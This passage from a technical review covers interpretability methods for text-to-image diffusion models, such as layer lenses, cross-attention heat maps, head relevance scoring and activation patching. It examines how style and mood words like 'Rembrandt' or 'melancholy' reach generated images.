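These experiments covered objects, animals and celebrities, so their layer numbers don't carry over to styles or moods. By analogy, the encoder might represent "Baroque" in an early layer and an obscure school of painting in a later one, and it might need still more layers to combine either style with a cow. A researcher could test this by running the lens on "a cow" and "a Baroque cow" with the same seeds and looking for the layer where the two series of images start to differ.

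The lens can also help explain why a prompt fails. For prompts about one coloured object or a simple relation between two, about 80% of the failures had a correct picture at some earlier layer. This seldom happened for rare animals and famous people, presumably because the encoder lacked the knowledge. If a request for Baroque lighting fails, checking the earlier layers can help distinguish a style the encoder doesn't know from one its later layers obscured. A poor picture from an early layer is weaker evidence than a good one, because the generator never trained on early layers and may be unable to use the information they contain.

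Later work has turned the method into numbers. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) applies it to similes, which generators can take too literally (a lawyer "like a shark" might come out with fins). The researchers run an object detector on the picture from each layer. They record the earliest layer where the literal object appears, the share of layers where it appears and whether it survives into the final image. The earliest layer becomes a score from 0 to 1:

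$$\frac{\text{layer} - 1}{\text{total layers} - 1}$$

An object that first appears at layer 8 of 24 scores 0.30. Replacing the object detector with an emotion or style classifier would give the same three measures for "melancholy", but they would have the same classifier problems as scores of finished pictures.

Another follow-up, *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026), seems to differ on how much the later layers do. It measured how similar each layer of Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder is to the last one. For the single prompt shown, the similarity rose quickly in the first few layers and then levelled off. But even at a cosine similarity of 0.98, a vector has a component perpendicular to the last layer's vector that is about a fifth of its length ($\sqrt{1 - 0.98^2} \approx 0.2$), which could be enough to decide whether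 the snail or the donut is pink. The paper also found that the tokens' vectors grow more alike with depth, as each takes on more of the whole sentence. By the last layer, some of the information about "Baroque" may therefore be in its neighbours' vectors.

### Rewriting a concept as a sum of other words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, described a concept through other words in the encoder's vocabulary. Their method, Conceptor, builds an artificial token

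$$w^{*} = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0$$

where each $w_i$ is the input embedding of an ordinary token and $\alpha_i$ is its weight.

To find the weights for "painter", the researchers generated 100 pictures of painters with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and added noise. A small network gave a weight to each of 5,000 candidate tokens, and the weighted sum replaced the noun in "a photo of a ...". They then adjusted the small network until the generator removed the noise as well as possible with this prompt. An extra term in the training objective pushed the result towards a sum that 50 tokens could represent.

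The sum for "painter" relied on words such as "Monet" and "Impressionism". To find out which words mattered in a given picture, the researchers removed one word at a time and regenerated the picture with the same seed. If the new picture was nearly identical, they left that word out permanently. In one example, removing "Monet" made the painting in the picture disappear. For 67 of 100 test pictures, the remaining words included the name of at least one famous artist, although the prompt had named none.

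One picture of "happiness" broke down mainly into the words "children" and "laughing". The generator had conveyed the mood mostly through the subject, so explaining the picture by its bright colours would have missed the main factor. The same could be true of "melancholy" if the sum of words representing it included "rain" or "widow".

These lists are fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the procedure with new pictures and new starting values, the ten words with the most weight stayed the same an average of 80% of the time for concrete concepts and 72% for abstract ones. The words don't always keep their ordinary meaning. "Link" on its own produces a video game character, but in the sum for "bridge" it adds a solid span.

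A more serious problem with treating the sum as the encoder's own account of the word is that Conceptor fits the weights through the whole generator, so the result reflects the denoising network as well as CLIP. The generator also removed noise from new pictures of a concept better when given the artificial token than when given the concept's own word, so the sum must differ from the word. It is best read as a description of the pictures in terms that the generator responds to.

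### Directions for mood and style

A concept with no unit of its own may still have a direction, which is a particular combination of many units. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but found no San Francisco unit. The team suggested that the information might lie in a direction or something more complicated. Sparse autoencoders search for such directions automatically.

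For a mood, the question is whether the word shifts the encoding the same way for every subject. If $E$ is the encoder's output, reduced to one vector per prompt, the shift for a subject $s$ is

$$d_s = E(\text{"a melancholy } s\text{"}) - E(\text{"a } s\text{"})$$

A researcher would compute the shift $d_s$ for subjects such as cows, streets and teapots, then average the cosine similarity over all pairs of shifts. An average near 1 would mean that "melancholy" shifts the subjects in much the same direction, and an average near 0 would mean that the direction depends on the subject.

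Subtracting the average embedding of many words is important here because embeddings can be similar for reasons unrelated to the words' meanings. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP's image encoder pictures of the words "Terrorism" and "Muslim" and got a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both were black text on white. After they subtracted the average, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still had a similarity of 0.52, which they report as a bias that CLIP learned from its data.

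There is some evidence that CLIP's concepts behave like directions. Goh and colleagues found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" sometimes gives "queen" in the image encoder when they ignored units that respond to spelling. Prakash and colleagues used a direction taken from a pair of prompts to make a picture of a child look more "sad", but they applied it to the generator's U-Net activations instead of the text embedding.

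Chefer and colleagues worked closer to the text embedding, changing the weight of one word in a sum. In images for "professor", the weight of "nerdy" controlled the man's baldness, glasses and suit, and also the library behind him. A direction for "melancholy" might likewise add rain and empty benches. None of these experiments measured whether a mood or style word shifts CLIP's text embedding consistently across subjects.

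### Meaning in tokens that stand for no word

Image generators usually extend every prompt to a fixed length with padding, filler tokens that represent no word. FLUX.1's fixed length is 512 tokens by default, so a ten-token prompt gets 502 tokens of padding. *Padding Tone* examined whether the padding ends up carrying any of the prompt's meaning.

*Padding Tone* (2025) tests six generators on 500 prompts, with ten images per prompt in each condition. The researchers encoded each prompt with its padding, then encoded a sequence of only padding to get "clean" vectors unaffected by the prompt. They used these clean vectors to replace the prompt's padding vectors in one condition and its word vectors in the other. If a generator still produces the requested picture when the word vectors are replaced, the prompt's padding vectors must contain its meaning.

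| Generators | Text encoder | Attention | Role of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL | frozen | cross-attention | effectively ignored |
| LDM, LLaMA-UNet | trained with the generator | cross-attention | carries meaning after text encoding |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 | frozen | joint | takes on information during denoising |

The effect was largest in LLaMA-UNet, which uses a language model as its encoder. Pictures made from its padding alone matched the prompt better than pictures made from the words alone. Most of the meaning was in the padding nearest the words. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17.

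For FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, the padding contained almost no information when it left the encoder, so the researchers repeated the replacement in FLUX.1 before every attention block at every denoising step. Pictures made from the padding alone then scored 0.22 against the prompt, compared with 0.10 for clean padding and 0.33 for the full prompt. When the prompt asked for a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch, the words alone produced the right scene, but only the picture made from the padding looked cozy.

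That is a single example, but it should concern anyone studying mood. Removing the prompt's padding from FLUX.1 left the average CLIP score at 0.33, so this standard score could completely miss the loss of a mood. A study that looks only at the token "cozy" could also miss it.

Each token in CLIP can draw only on earlier ones, so the marker at the end of the text can draw on the whole prompt. *Padding Tone* finds that SDXL gets a CLIP score of 0.30 with this marker alone, compared with 0.34 with all the tokens. *STEDiff* (2026) finds that a single end marker is enough for Stable Diffusion to produce an image similar to the one from the full prompt.

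*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that CLIP's padding also picks up the prompt's meaning, because the encoder doesn't prevent this. This seems to conflict with the result for Stable Diffusion 2, perhaps partly because the model in *STEDiff* pads with copies of the end marker, while *Padding Tone* treats that marker separately. Padding can also contain information that a generator has never learned to use.

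### When the encoder is a language model

When a language model replaces CLIP or T5 as the text encoder, the quality of the results depends on which layer's output the generator receives. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tested single layers of Mistral-7B, which has 33. The 15th worked better than the last, perhaps because the final layers specialise in predicting the next word. No single Mistral layer did as well as the last layer of T5.

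*GRAN-TED* (2025) describes a remedy that recent research favours, which is to normalise the output of every layer and average the results:

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_i)$$

In such a generator, an early, vague representation of "Baroque" influences the picture along with the final one. Pictures generated from single layers would then show components of the prompt vector rather than steps in computing it.

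Language models also add tokens that represent nothing in the user's request. Many take input in a chat format, so the software wraps the prompt in a fixed template. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traces those template tokens through joint attention. In the first layer, the image tokens take in meaning from the prompt's words. In the second, the template tokens pick up the object's identity from the image tokens, and deeper layers can then use the template tokens instead of the words. This resembles what happens to FLUX.1's padding, although a style might not be passed along in the same way as an object's identity.

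Developers disagree about how much a better encoder helps. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that larger encoders gave higher scores on GenEval, a benchmark for objects, colours and positions, with no sign of levelling off. But the models were only partly trained, and GenEval has little to do with mood. The same report says that adding one character to a four-character idiom changed the picture markedly, although the meaning stayed the same. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) argues that the image model largely combines the words itself, which would make very large encoders unnecessary.

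### What the generator takes from the encoder

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) argues that most of the meaning comes from the text encoder. The researchers trained simple probes to predict how people had rated the attributes of objects, and traced the probes' success to CLIP's encoding of the text. During denoising, the attributes became harder to tell apart. The researchers conclude that the diffusion process works as a visual decoder for meanings CLIP has already supplied.

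This is compatible with the claim that the image model combines the words. CLIP might supply what "Baroque" and "cow" mean while the denoising network works out what a Baroque cow looks like. But a probe only shows that information is present. In a generator with cross-attention, the prompt's vectors reach the picture through the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. If $u$ is a direction in the text embedding and a layer has

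$$uW_K = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad uW_V = 0$$

then moving the embedding along $u$ changes nothing in that layer, however easily a probe reads the mood from it. The encoder determines what is available, and the generator's weights determine how much of it reaches the picture.

The gap may be wider in music, where an encoder such as ACE-Step's was never trained on recordings. All of these experiments used image generators, although Deep Floyd's T5 belongs to the same family as the encoders in MusicGen and Stable Audio Open. In principle, the Diffusion Lens could work for music generators by generating several clips per layer instead of images.

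## Tracing style words to image regions and attention heads

While a model runs, researchers can record the cross-attention weights that each position in the latent gives to the prompt's tokens. The weights for one word form a heat map over the finished picture, and much of the research on style words starts from these maps.

### Building a heat map for one word

The standard method comes from Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, who worked with Stable Diffusion 2.0. For a given word $k$, every attention head in every layer produces a small grid of weights at each denoising step. The grids differ in size because the U-Net shrinks and enlarges the latent. The researchers therefore enlarge them all to the size of the picture and add them up:

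$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{\ell} \tilde{F}_{t,k,\ell}^{(i)}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde{F}$ is an enlarged grid, $t$ runs over the steps, $i$ over the layers and $\ell$ over the heads. To get a region with a definite edge (a mask), they keep the pixels where the sum is at least a set fraction of its highest value. A fraction of 0.4 worked best.

A person can check the masks for words that name objects. Tang and colleagues generated 200 pictures, outlined by hand the objects named by countable nouns, and compared the outlines with the masks. They measured overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. The masks scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at the best cutoff, while marking the whole picture scored about 0.2.

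No correct outline exists for most other words, so raters judged how well the maps for 2,800 words reflected each word. They scored the maps for adjectives, verbs and nouns close to "good". However, the researchers dropped a word if any of its three raters found it too abstract to interpret, which could easily happen to "melancholy". The evidence for the method is therefore strongest for nouns and weakest for moods.

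Cole and Grierson (2025), in *Attention of a Kiss*, saw a similar difference in Wan2.1, an open video generator. The map for "cat" followed the animal through the video, and the map for "kiss" clustered more loosely around the lips. Maps for abstract or ambiguous words were sometimes unintelligible.

Adding up all the steps also hides the timing, so a summed map could look much the same whether a word's weight reaches a region early or late. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) keeps the steps separate and compares a word in the ordinary prompt with the same word in a negative prompt, which lists things to avoid. The weight for "glasses" was on a woman's head within the first four steps in the ordinary prompt, but took until the eighth step in the negative prompt because the face had to appear first.

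### Where object words and style words overlap

Ferrara and colleagues used these maps to test whether SDXL separates the subject of a painting from its style. They took 80 objects from a standard image dataset and 50 styles from WikiArt, an online art collection. The styles comprised 23 artists and 27 movements. Every combination went into four templates:

- a painting of a cow in the Rembrandt style
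- a Rembrandt painting of a cow
- a cow in the Rembrandt style
- a cow with Rembrandt style

That makes 80 × 50 × 4 = 16,000 prompts. For each picture, the researchers computed the IoU between the mask of the object word and the mask of the style word. In some pictures, though, the masks of all the words overlap heavily, so they also needed a baseline. They averaged the IoU over all pairs that combine the object word or the style word with one of the remaining words, then took the difference:

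$$\Delta = \text{mIoU}_{B} - \text{IoU}_{CS}$$

$\text{mIoU}_B$ is the baseline and $\text{IoU}_{CS}$ is the overlap of content and style. A positive $\Delta$ means the object and style words overlap less than other pairs do.

In an invented example, suppose the mask for "cow" covers 3,000 pixels, the mask for "Rembrandt" covers 4,000, and they share 1,000. The union is 3,000 + 4,000 − 1,000 = 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000/6,000, or about 0.17. In "a cow with Rembrandt style", the three remaining words give six baseline pairs. If their IoUs are 0.45, 0.35, 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40, the baseline is 0.40 and $\Delta$ is +0.23. If the style mask lay mostly on the animal and shared 2,500 pixels with it, the IoU would be 2,500/4,500, or 0.56, and $\Delta$ would be −0.16.

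On average, object and style masks overlapped less than the baseline pairs by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate difference. The difference was statistically significant at every cutoff, but with 16,000 pictures even a trivial one could be, so its size is more informative. $\Delta$ hardly depended on the template but varied a lot with the object and the style.

| | Among the highest average $\Delta$ | Lowest average $\Delta$ |
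|---|---|---|
| Objects | giraffe 0.43, banana 0.39, sheep 0.37 | bed 0.04, hot dog 0.04, person 0.03 |
| Artists | Dürer 0.35, Sargent 0.33, Dalí 0.29 | van Gogh 0.12, Kirchner 0.09, Rembrandt −0.07 |
| Movements | New Realism 0.39, Rococo 0.38, Minimalism 0.35 | Abstract Expressionism 0.11, Expressionism 0.09, Baroque 0.07 |

Ferrara and colleagues conclude that figurative movements give more separation and abstract ones less. In their table, however, Baroque, a figurative movement, has the lowest separation, and Minimalism has one of the highest. Composition may explain more of the variation than whether a movement is figurative. The researchers note that in pictures with a low $\Delta$, the subject blends into the background. A giraffe against an open sky gives two distinct regions however the model represents style, whereas a picture with the same brushstrokes across subject and background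 has no such border.

Rembrandt is the only artist with a negative average. In the picture of the cow, the model seems to have applied his style partly by dressing the animal, since the region for the style word included its clothes. When the prompt asked for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, the picture also contained a woman. In both cases, the artist's name added content to the picture as well as a manner of painting. Ferrara and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this, but they didn't test it.

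They also describe a positive $\Delta$ as rare for Rembrandt and give "person" as an example. But his average is −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so about a third of the values are positive if they are roughly normally distributed. They explain the positive $\Delta$ for "person" by saying that Rembrandt's many self-portraits make the style word attend to faces. This is odd, because a style mask on the face should overlap with the mask for "person" and lower $\Delta$, unless the mask for "person" leaves out the face.

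### What a heat map leaves out

One of the clearest separations in *The Cow of Rembrandt* comes from a prompt for a giraffe in the style of Analytical Cubism. The map for "giraffe" covers the animal, and the map for "Analytical Cubism" covers most of the rest of the image. But the giraffe in a Cubist painting should look Cubist too. If the animal is broken into facets, the style has affected an area outside its own map.

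The cutoff is one reason this can happen. Suppose the weight on "Cubism" is 1.0 at its brightest point in the background and 0.3 all over the giraffe. With a cutoff of 0.4, the mask leaves out the giraffe, even though the word contributes to every part of it.

Style information can also reach the image through other tokens. In "a Rembrandt painting of a cow", the vector for "cow" can contain information about the painter, so an image position that puts all its attention weight on "cow" might still receive some of Rembrandt's style. In "a cow with Rembrandt style", "cow" comes before "Rembrandt", so its vector can't contain that information, but the end marker's vector can. An attention map for the word "Rembrandt" doesn't include the end marker.

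A large attention weight doesn't prove that a token has much influence, either. A token's contribution at a position is its weight multiplied by its value vector. If one token has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.08. Another token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 makes a contribution of length 0.3, nearly four times as large.

The start-of-text marker in Stable Diffusion is an extreme case of this mismatch. *Object-Conditioned Energy-Based Attention Map Alignment in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that this marker consistently gets the most attention of all tokens. Yet it carries no information about the prompt, because nothing comes before it and CLIP therefore gives it the same vector every time. Researchers often exclude the marker and rescale the remaining weights, which makes the maps easier to read but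 hides how little attention the words received.

Tang and colleagues separated location from appearance more directly. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and recorded all the cross-attention maps. They then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" but forced the model to reuse the recorded maps. The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey for "metallic" and wooden for "wooden". Since the attention weights were identical, the difference must have entered through the value vectors, which a heat map doesn't show.

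The shed should have stayed the same if the adjective affected only its noun. Tang and colleagues also found that adjectives tend to spread beyond the nouns they describe across 1,000 ordinary captions. On average, the adjective's mask covered 78% of the noun's mask, while the noun's mask covered only 62% of the adjective's. Since adjectives like "rusty" spread this way, we have little reason to expect a style word to stay in one region.

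### Removing and inserting words

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) test whether each word in a Stable Diffusion prompt matters by removing one word at a time and regenerating the image with the same seed. For each attention head, they compare how the contributions are distributed over the tokens before and after the removal. The more the two distributions diverge, the higher the head's "spike score". Using prompts that combine several things or describe relations between them, they report that heads specialise in systematic ways across the denoising steps.

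For "Rembrandt", this would give a list of heads whose weights change when his name is removed. But some of those changes may be indirect, because once the early steps produce a different picture, later heads receive different queries. Tang and colleagues decided against methods based on small changes to the input because even minor changes produced significantly different pictures in their pilot experiments. A high spike score is therefore a reason to test a head by changing the head itself.

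*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) inserts a concept partway through denoising and records whether it appears in the final picture. It then compares the success rates with SDXL's attention maps. The map for the concept's word was often clearer and more concentrated when the concept was inserted at a step with a high success rate, and it was weaker or less coherent at steps with low success rates. The maps therefore have some relation to the word's influence on the picture. However, the comparison is visual and covers only a few concepts, and a style that affects the whole picture might never produce a concentrated map.

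### Scoring and weakening heads

A map summed over all heads hides any differences between them. In Wan2.1, Cole and Grierson found one head that consistently followed the cat's outline and another with a more global pattern. *Patch Explorer* (2025) presents an interface that lets users change individual heads, for example to add a unicorn's horn to a horse.

*Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2025) scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 34 concepts, such as colour, animals, material and image style. GPT-4o supplied ten words for each concept, including "abstract", "cartoon", "sepia" and "pop art" for image style.

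The researchers score each head while the model generates 2,100 varied pictures in 50 steps each. At every step, they pick one word per concept at random and compute each head's key for it. They compare these keys with the picture's queries, apply the softmax and average the weights over all positions. The concept with the highest average gets one point for that head. This gives 2,100 × 50 = 105,000 points per head. A concept's points across the 128 heads, rescaled to add up to 128, form its head relevance vector.

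Giving the winning concept one point, whatever the margin, prevents some heads from dominating. The typical size of the scores before the softmax was 8.1 times larger in one head than in another, and large scores push the softmax towards all-or-nothing weights. However, each point must go to one of the 34 concepts even if none fits. The list also has no concept for mood. "Sad" appears only under facial expressions, so it's unclear which concept would get the points from a head that responds to gloomy landscapes.

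So far the method only summarizes attention, so the researchers also tested whether the heads affect the image. They multiplied a head's attention maps for the prompt's words by −2 at every step, starting with the head most relevant to a concept and adding the others in order. They then repeated the test starting with the least relevant head. In one picture of a copper object, the copper disappeared after they changed the 11 heads most relevant to material. In the opposite order, it remained visible until they had changed 71.

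The test for image style used prompts such as "a cubist style painting of a castle" and tracked the CLIP score between the picture and the style word. With a good ranking, this score should fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second. The area between the two curves was 9.46, compared with an average of −0.50 for three random rankings, which is good evidence that the ranking captures something about style. The evidence is weaker for material, where the area was 6.63 and one random ranking reached 5.85.

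Multiplying by −2 reverses a head's contribution and doubles it, rather than just switching the head off, so it may push the picture away from the concept. The researchers found that weakening worked well with factors below 0, so the heads may not be necessary for the style. The change also affects every word in the prompt, including "castle". The results show that changing these heads can destroy a style, but not that the heads normally create it.

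Strengthening changed little when the concept was already in the picture, but it helped when the model had to add a style to an existing image. Park and colleagues combined strengthening with Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that reuses attention maps from the original picture. The average CLIP score for style edits rose from 0.312 to 0.342, and the strengthened version got about three times as many votes from human raters as plain Prompt-to-Prompt.

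The same vectors can correct misread words. Stable Diffusion tends to respond to "a vase in lavender color" with lavender plants. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied each head's map for "lavender" by the corresponding entry of

$$r = 2\,v_{\text{colour}} - v_{\text{plants}}$$

where each $v$ is a head relevance vector. This strengthens heads that favour colour and weakens those that favour plants. Over ten ambiguous prompts with ten seeds each, the share of misinterpretations fell from 63.0% to 15.9% according to human raters. The word and its embedding stayed the same, so much of the misreading must depend on how the heads use the embedding. Someone could try the same with "Rembrandt", strengthening the style heads and weakening those for clothing, to see whether the cow loses its clothes and keeps the lighting.

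The heads relevant to a concept stayed largely the same over the 50 steps. The approach also worked in SDXL, which has about 1,300 cross-attention heads, though less selectively in the researchers' example. A sofa disappeared only after they had weakened the 211 heads most relevant to furniture, and it remained when they weakened the 711 least relevant.

Head scores can also improve heat maps. In a follow-up, *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) generated 100 pictures of animals and compared masks made from the heat maps with outlines from segmentation software. Masks from the 30 most relevant heads had an IoU of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for all 128 heads and 0.62 for the 30 least relevant. Even the least relevant heads followed the animals fairly well, so relevance is a matter of degree.

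The maps were more revealing for a prompt about "a mouse and other office objects", which produced both a rodent and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", maps from the animal heads highlighted only the rodent, while maps from the electronics heads highlighted only the computer mouse. Mapping a style word in the same way would use only the style heads, but the study didn't cover styles.

### Changing what a head contributes

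Park and colleagues' interventions rescale attention weights, so they still don't reveal what the heads add to the picture. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, examined that part. Cross-attention adds the following to the activations:

$$\Delta h = A \cdot c\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

$A$ holds the attention weights and $c$ holds the prompt's embeddings. $A$ determines where each token affects the image, and $W_{OV}$ determines how. A heat map shows only $A$. $W_{OV}$ is fixed after training, so researchers can study it without generating an image.

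Bae and colleagues split each head's $W_{OV}$ into simple components with a singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each component responds to one direction in the text embedding, $u_i$, and adds one direction to the picture's activations, $v_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. To find the components for van Gogh, the researchers compared prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged each prompt's token embeddings into one vector, $\bar{c}$, and gave every component the score

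$$\sigma_i\left(\langle \bar{c}_{\text{style}}, u_i\rangle - \langle \bar{c}_{\text{base}}, u_i\rangle\right)$$

where the angle brackets measure how far a vector extends along $u_i$. If a component has strength 3 and the two prompts extend 0.5 and 0.1 along its direction, its score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The researchers ranked the components of all heads by the size of this score, ignoring its sign, and selected the highest-ranked ones, usually 10% to 20% of the total. During generation, they multiplied the selected components by 0 to remove them or by more than 1 to amplify them.

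In Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15–20% was enough to eliminate a concept, and removing more than 30% could damage the picture in general. When the researchers kept only the selected components and removed all others, the pictures for van Gogh and Picasso showed stylistic patterns without the scene. The components for van Gogh and Monet partly overlapped, as one might expect of related painters. These results go further than a heat map because the intervention leaves the attention formula alone and changes what passes through it. (The attention weights can still shift as the picture changes.)

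Still, a fifth of all components is a lot for one painter, and the selection depends on the prompts. If "in Van Gogh style" moves the averaged embedding towards paintings in general, the selected components will include some that any painter's name would activate. Removing the Van Gogh components and then asking for a Rembrandt would show how much the two painters' components overlap.

The numerical tests cover only nudity. Removing the top 20% of components from Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the share of prompts that produced nudity from 25.0% to 4.2% on one benchmark, and from 97.9% to 41.1% on a much harder one. Bae and colleagues found that the nudity components produced whole human figures, unlike the style components, so these results may not apply to painters' styles. The evidence for van Gogh and Picasso consists of example pictures. Measuring style similarity before and after the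 removal, and comparing the change with that from removing equally many random components, would quantify the effect, but would not show how later layers turn the directions $v_i$ into visible brushstrokes.

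## Finding the layers that carry a concept and changing them

Activation patching is a more direct test than weakening attention heads. Here it means giving one layer the prompt for a different concept and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the picture or music changes to match that concept, the layer can convey at least part of it.

### Activation patching step by step

In *TADA!*, Staniszewski and colleagues applied activation patching to music, using captions such as a description of a Hindustani classical piece with a joyful atmosphere. For that caption, the procedure is:

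1. Write a counterfactual prompt pair. The second prompt says "sorrowful" and is otherwise identical.
2. Generate a clip from the joyful prompt and save the keys and values that each cross-attention layer computes.
3. Generate a clip from the sorrowful prompt without any changes.
4. Generate from the sorrowful prompt again, but replace one layer's keys and values with the saved ones.
5. Score all three clips for similarity to a text that names the concept, such as "happy music".

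The researchers repeat the last two steps for every layer, using many prompt pairs and seeds. A layer's impact is the share of the full effect that it achieves alone:

$$I = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{sorrowful}}}{s_{\text{joyful}} - s_{\text{sorrowful}}}$$

In an invented example, the sorrowful clip scores 0.20, the joyful clip 0.44 and the patched clip 0.26. The impact is then

$$\frac{0.26 - 0.20}{0.44 - 0.20} = \frac{0.06}{0.24} = 0.25$$

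Changing the prompt for this layer alone has a quarter of the effect of changing it for every layer. Staniszewski and colleagues select layers with an impact of at least 0.10, so this layer, at 0.25, would qualify.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the two prompts produce clips with nearly the same score. If the full change raises the score only from 0.20 to 0.22, an error of 0.01 in the patched clip's score shifts the impact by 0.5. This is a particular risk for mood, because generators convey pleasantness weakly. The impacts of different layers also don't have to add up to 1. Two layers might have little effect separately but a large effect together, and patching one layer at a time would miss both.

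In a generator with cross-attention, a layer's cross-attention keys and values depend only on the prompt, so copying them from a run with another prompt has the same effect as giving that layer the other prompt. Several image studies do this.

### Where style enters a U-Net

The early work on images used a different kind of patching. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, ran Stable Diffusion once normally and once with random noise added to the embedding of a word such as "Van Gogh". In a third run, they kept the noise but copied in one layer's activations from the normal run at every denoising step. If this restored the style, they counted the layer as causal.

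*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* found causal layers throughout the U-Net, which differed by attribute. The U-Net's first self-attention layer, for example, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the CLIP text encoder, only the first self-attention layer mattered, at the last token of the phrase that names the concept, and this was true for all four attributes. Changing that layer's weights was enough to remove an artist's style.

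Surprisingly, the U-Net's cross-attention layers mostly didn't seem to matter, although the prompt enters the U-Net only through them. One possible reason is that restoring a single cross-attention layer leaves all the others with the noisy prompt. But restoring a self-attention layer brings in information about the normal run's half-finished picture, which may already look like a van Gogh. The effect of restoring it could show how the network passes on an existing look, rather than where the artist's name influences the picture.

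The method also worked less well on newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single causal layer in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd. So they gave a few adjacent cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name and gave the rest the full prompt. If the CLIP score for the original prompt dropped, those layers controlled the style. They also tested objects and facts, such as who the British monarch is. Each controlling group contained two to five layers, and the table lists the first layer of each group.

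| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

In SDXL, withholding an artist's name from three of the 70 cross-attention layers can remove the style. The layers that carry a concept were in the same places in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on images from Midjourney. This suggests that their location depends more on the architecture than on the later training. In DeepFloyd, however, the location changed with the prompt, so facts about the British monarch and the US president depended on different layers.

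Basu and colleagues tested only groups of adjacent layers, so their search could miss some styles. If a style could enter through either of two layers far apart, withholding its name from one group of layers would change little.

### Style in diffusion transformers

Giving a layer a different prompt is harder with joint attention. The tenth layer, for example, takes in text vectors that nine layers have already modified, so it can't use a new prompt straight from the text encoder. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) handles this by running both prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and copying only the text keys and values.

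One study looked for the layers that control written words in a picture, such as the lettering on a sign. One layer of 24 was enough to control the lettering in Stable Diffusion 3, one of 22 in DeepFloyd and three of 70 in SDXL (layers 55 to 57). When the prompt patched into these layers also described a different scene, the picture kept its original scene and changed only the lettering. The study didn't test style, but its results suggest that style enters through other layers. If this study and the one that located style in SDXL number the layers the same way, the layers for lettering come well after those for style.

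Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied style directly, in PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX.1. Instead of patching every block, they first ranked the blocks by how much the concept's tokens add to the picture. For text token $j$ and image position $i$, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{O} \right\rVert$$

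where $h$ runs over the heads, $a$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the token's value vector and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. A large weight on a tiny value vector counts for little here, which avoids one of the problems with heat maps. The researchers averaged the contributions over positions, prompts and seeds. To check the ranking, they gave the top blocks a neutral prompt (for Batman, one about "a character") and looked at whether the concept disappeared.

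Most concepts were concentrated in a few of SANA's 10 blocks but spread more widely over PixArt-α's 28. In PixArt-α, withholding an artist's name from the top four blocks was enough to remove the style for about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and van Gogh's about 12.

Those counts depend on the test used to decide that a style has gone. Zarei and colleagues used the style descriptor from Somepalli and colleagues with a fixed threshold, but Frochte's results show that the same score means different things for different artists. Van Gogh may need more blocks partly because pictures in his style start further above the threshold. The average score also fell only modestly in a comparison using six blocks, from 0.85 to 0.78, so much of the measurable style seems to remain in the average picture. Still, the ranking does nearly as well as a much slower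 exhaustive search for the best six adjacent blocks, which lowered the score to 0.77.

Retraining gives some independent support for the idea that a few blocks carry an artist's style. When the researchers trained PixArt-α to forget each of 30 artists' styles, changing only five blocks worked about as well as changing the whole model and did less damage to other concepts.

### A few shared layers in music generators

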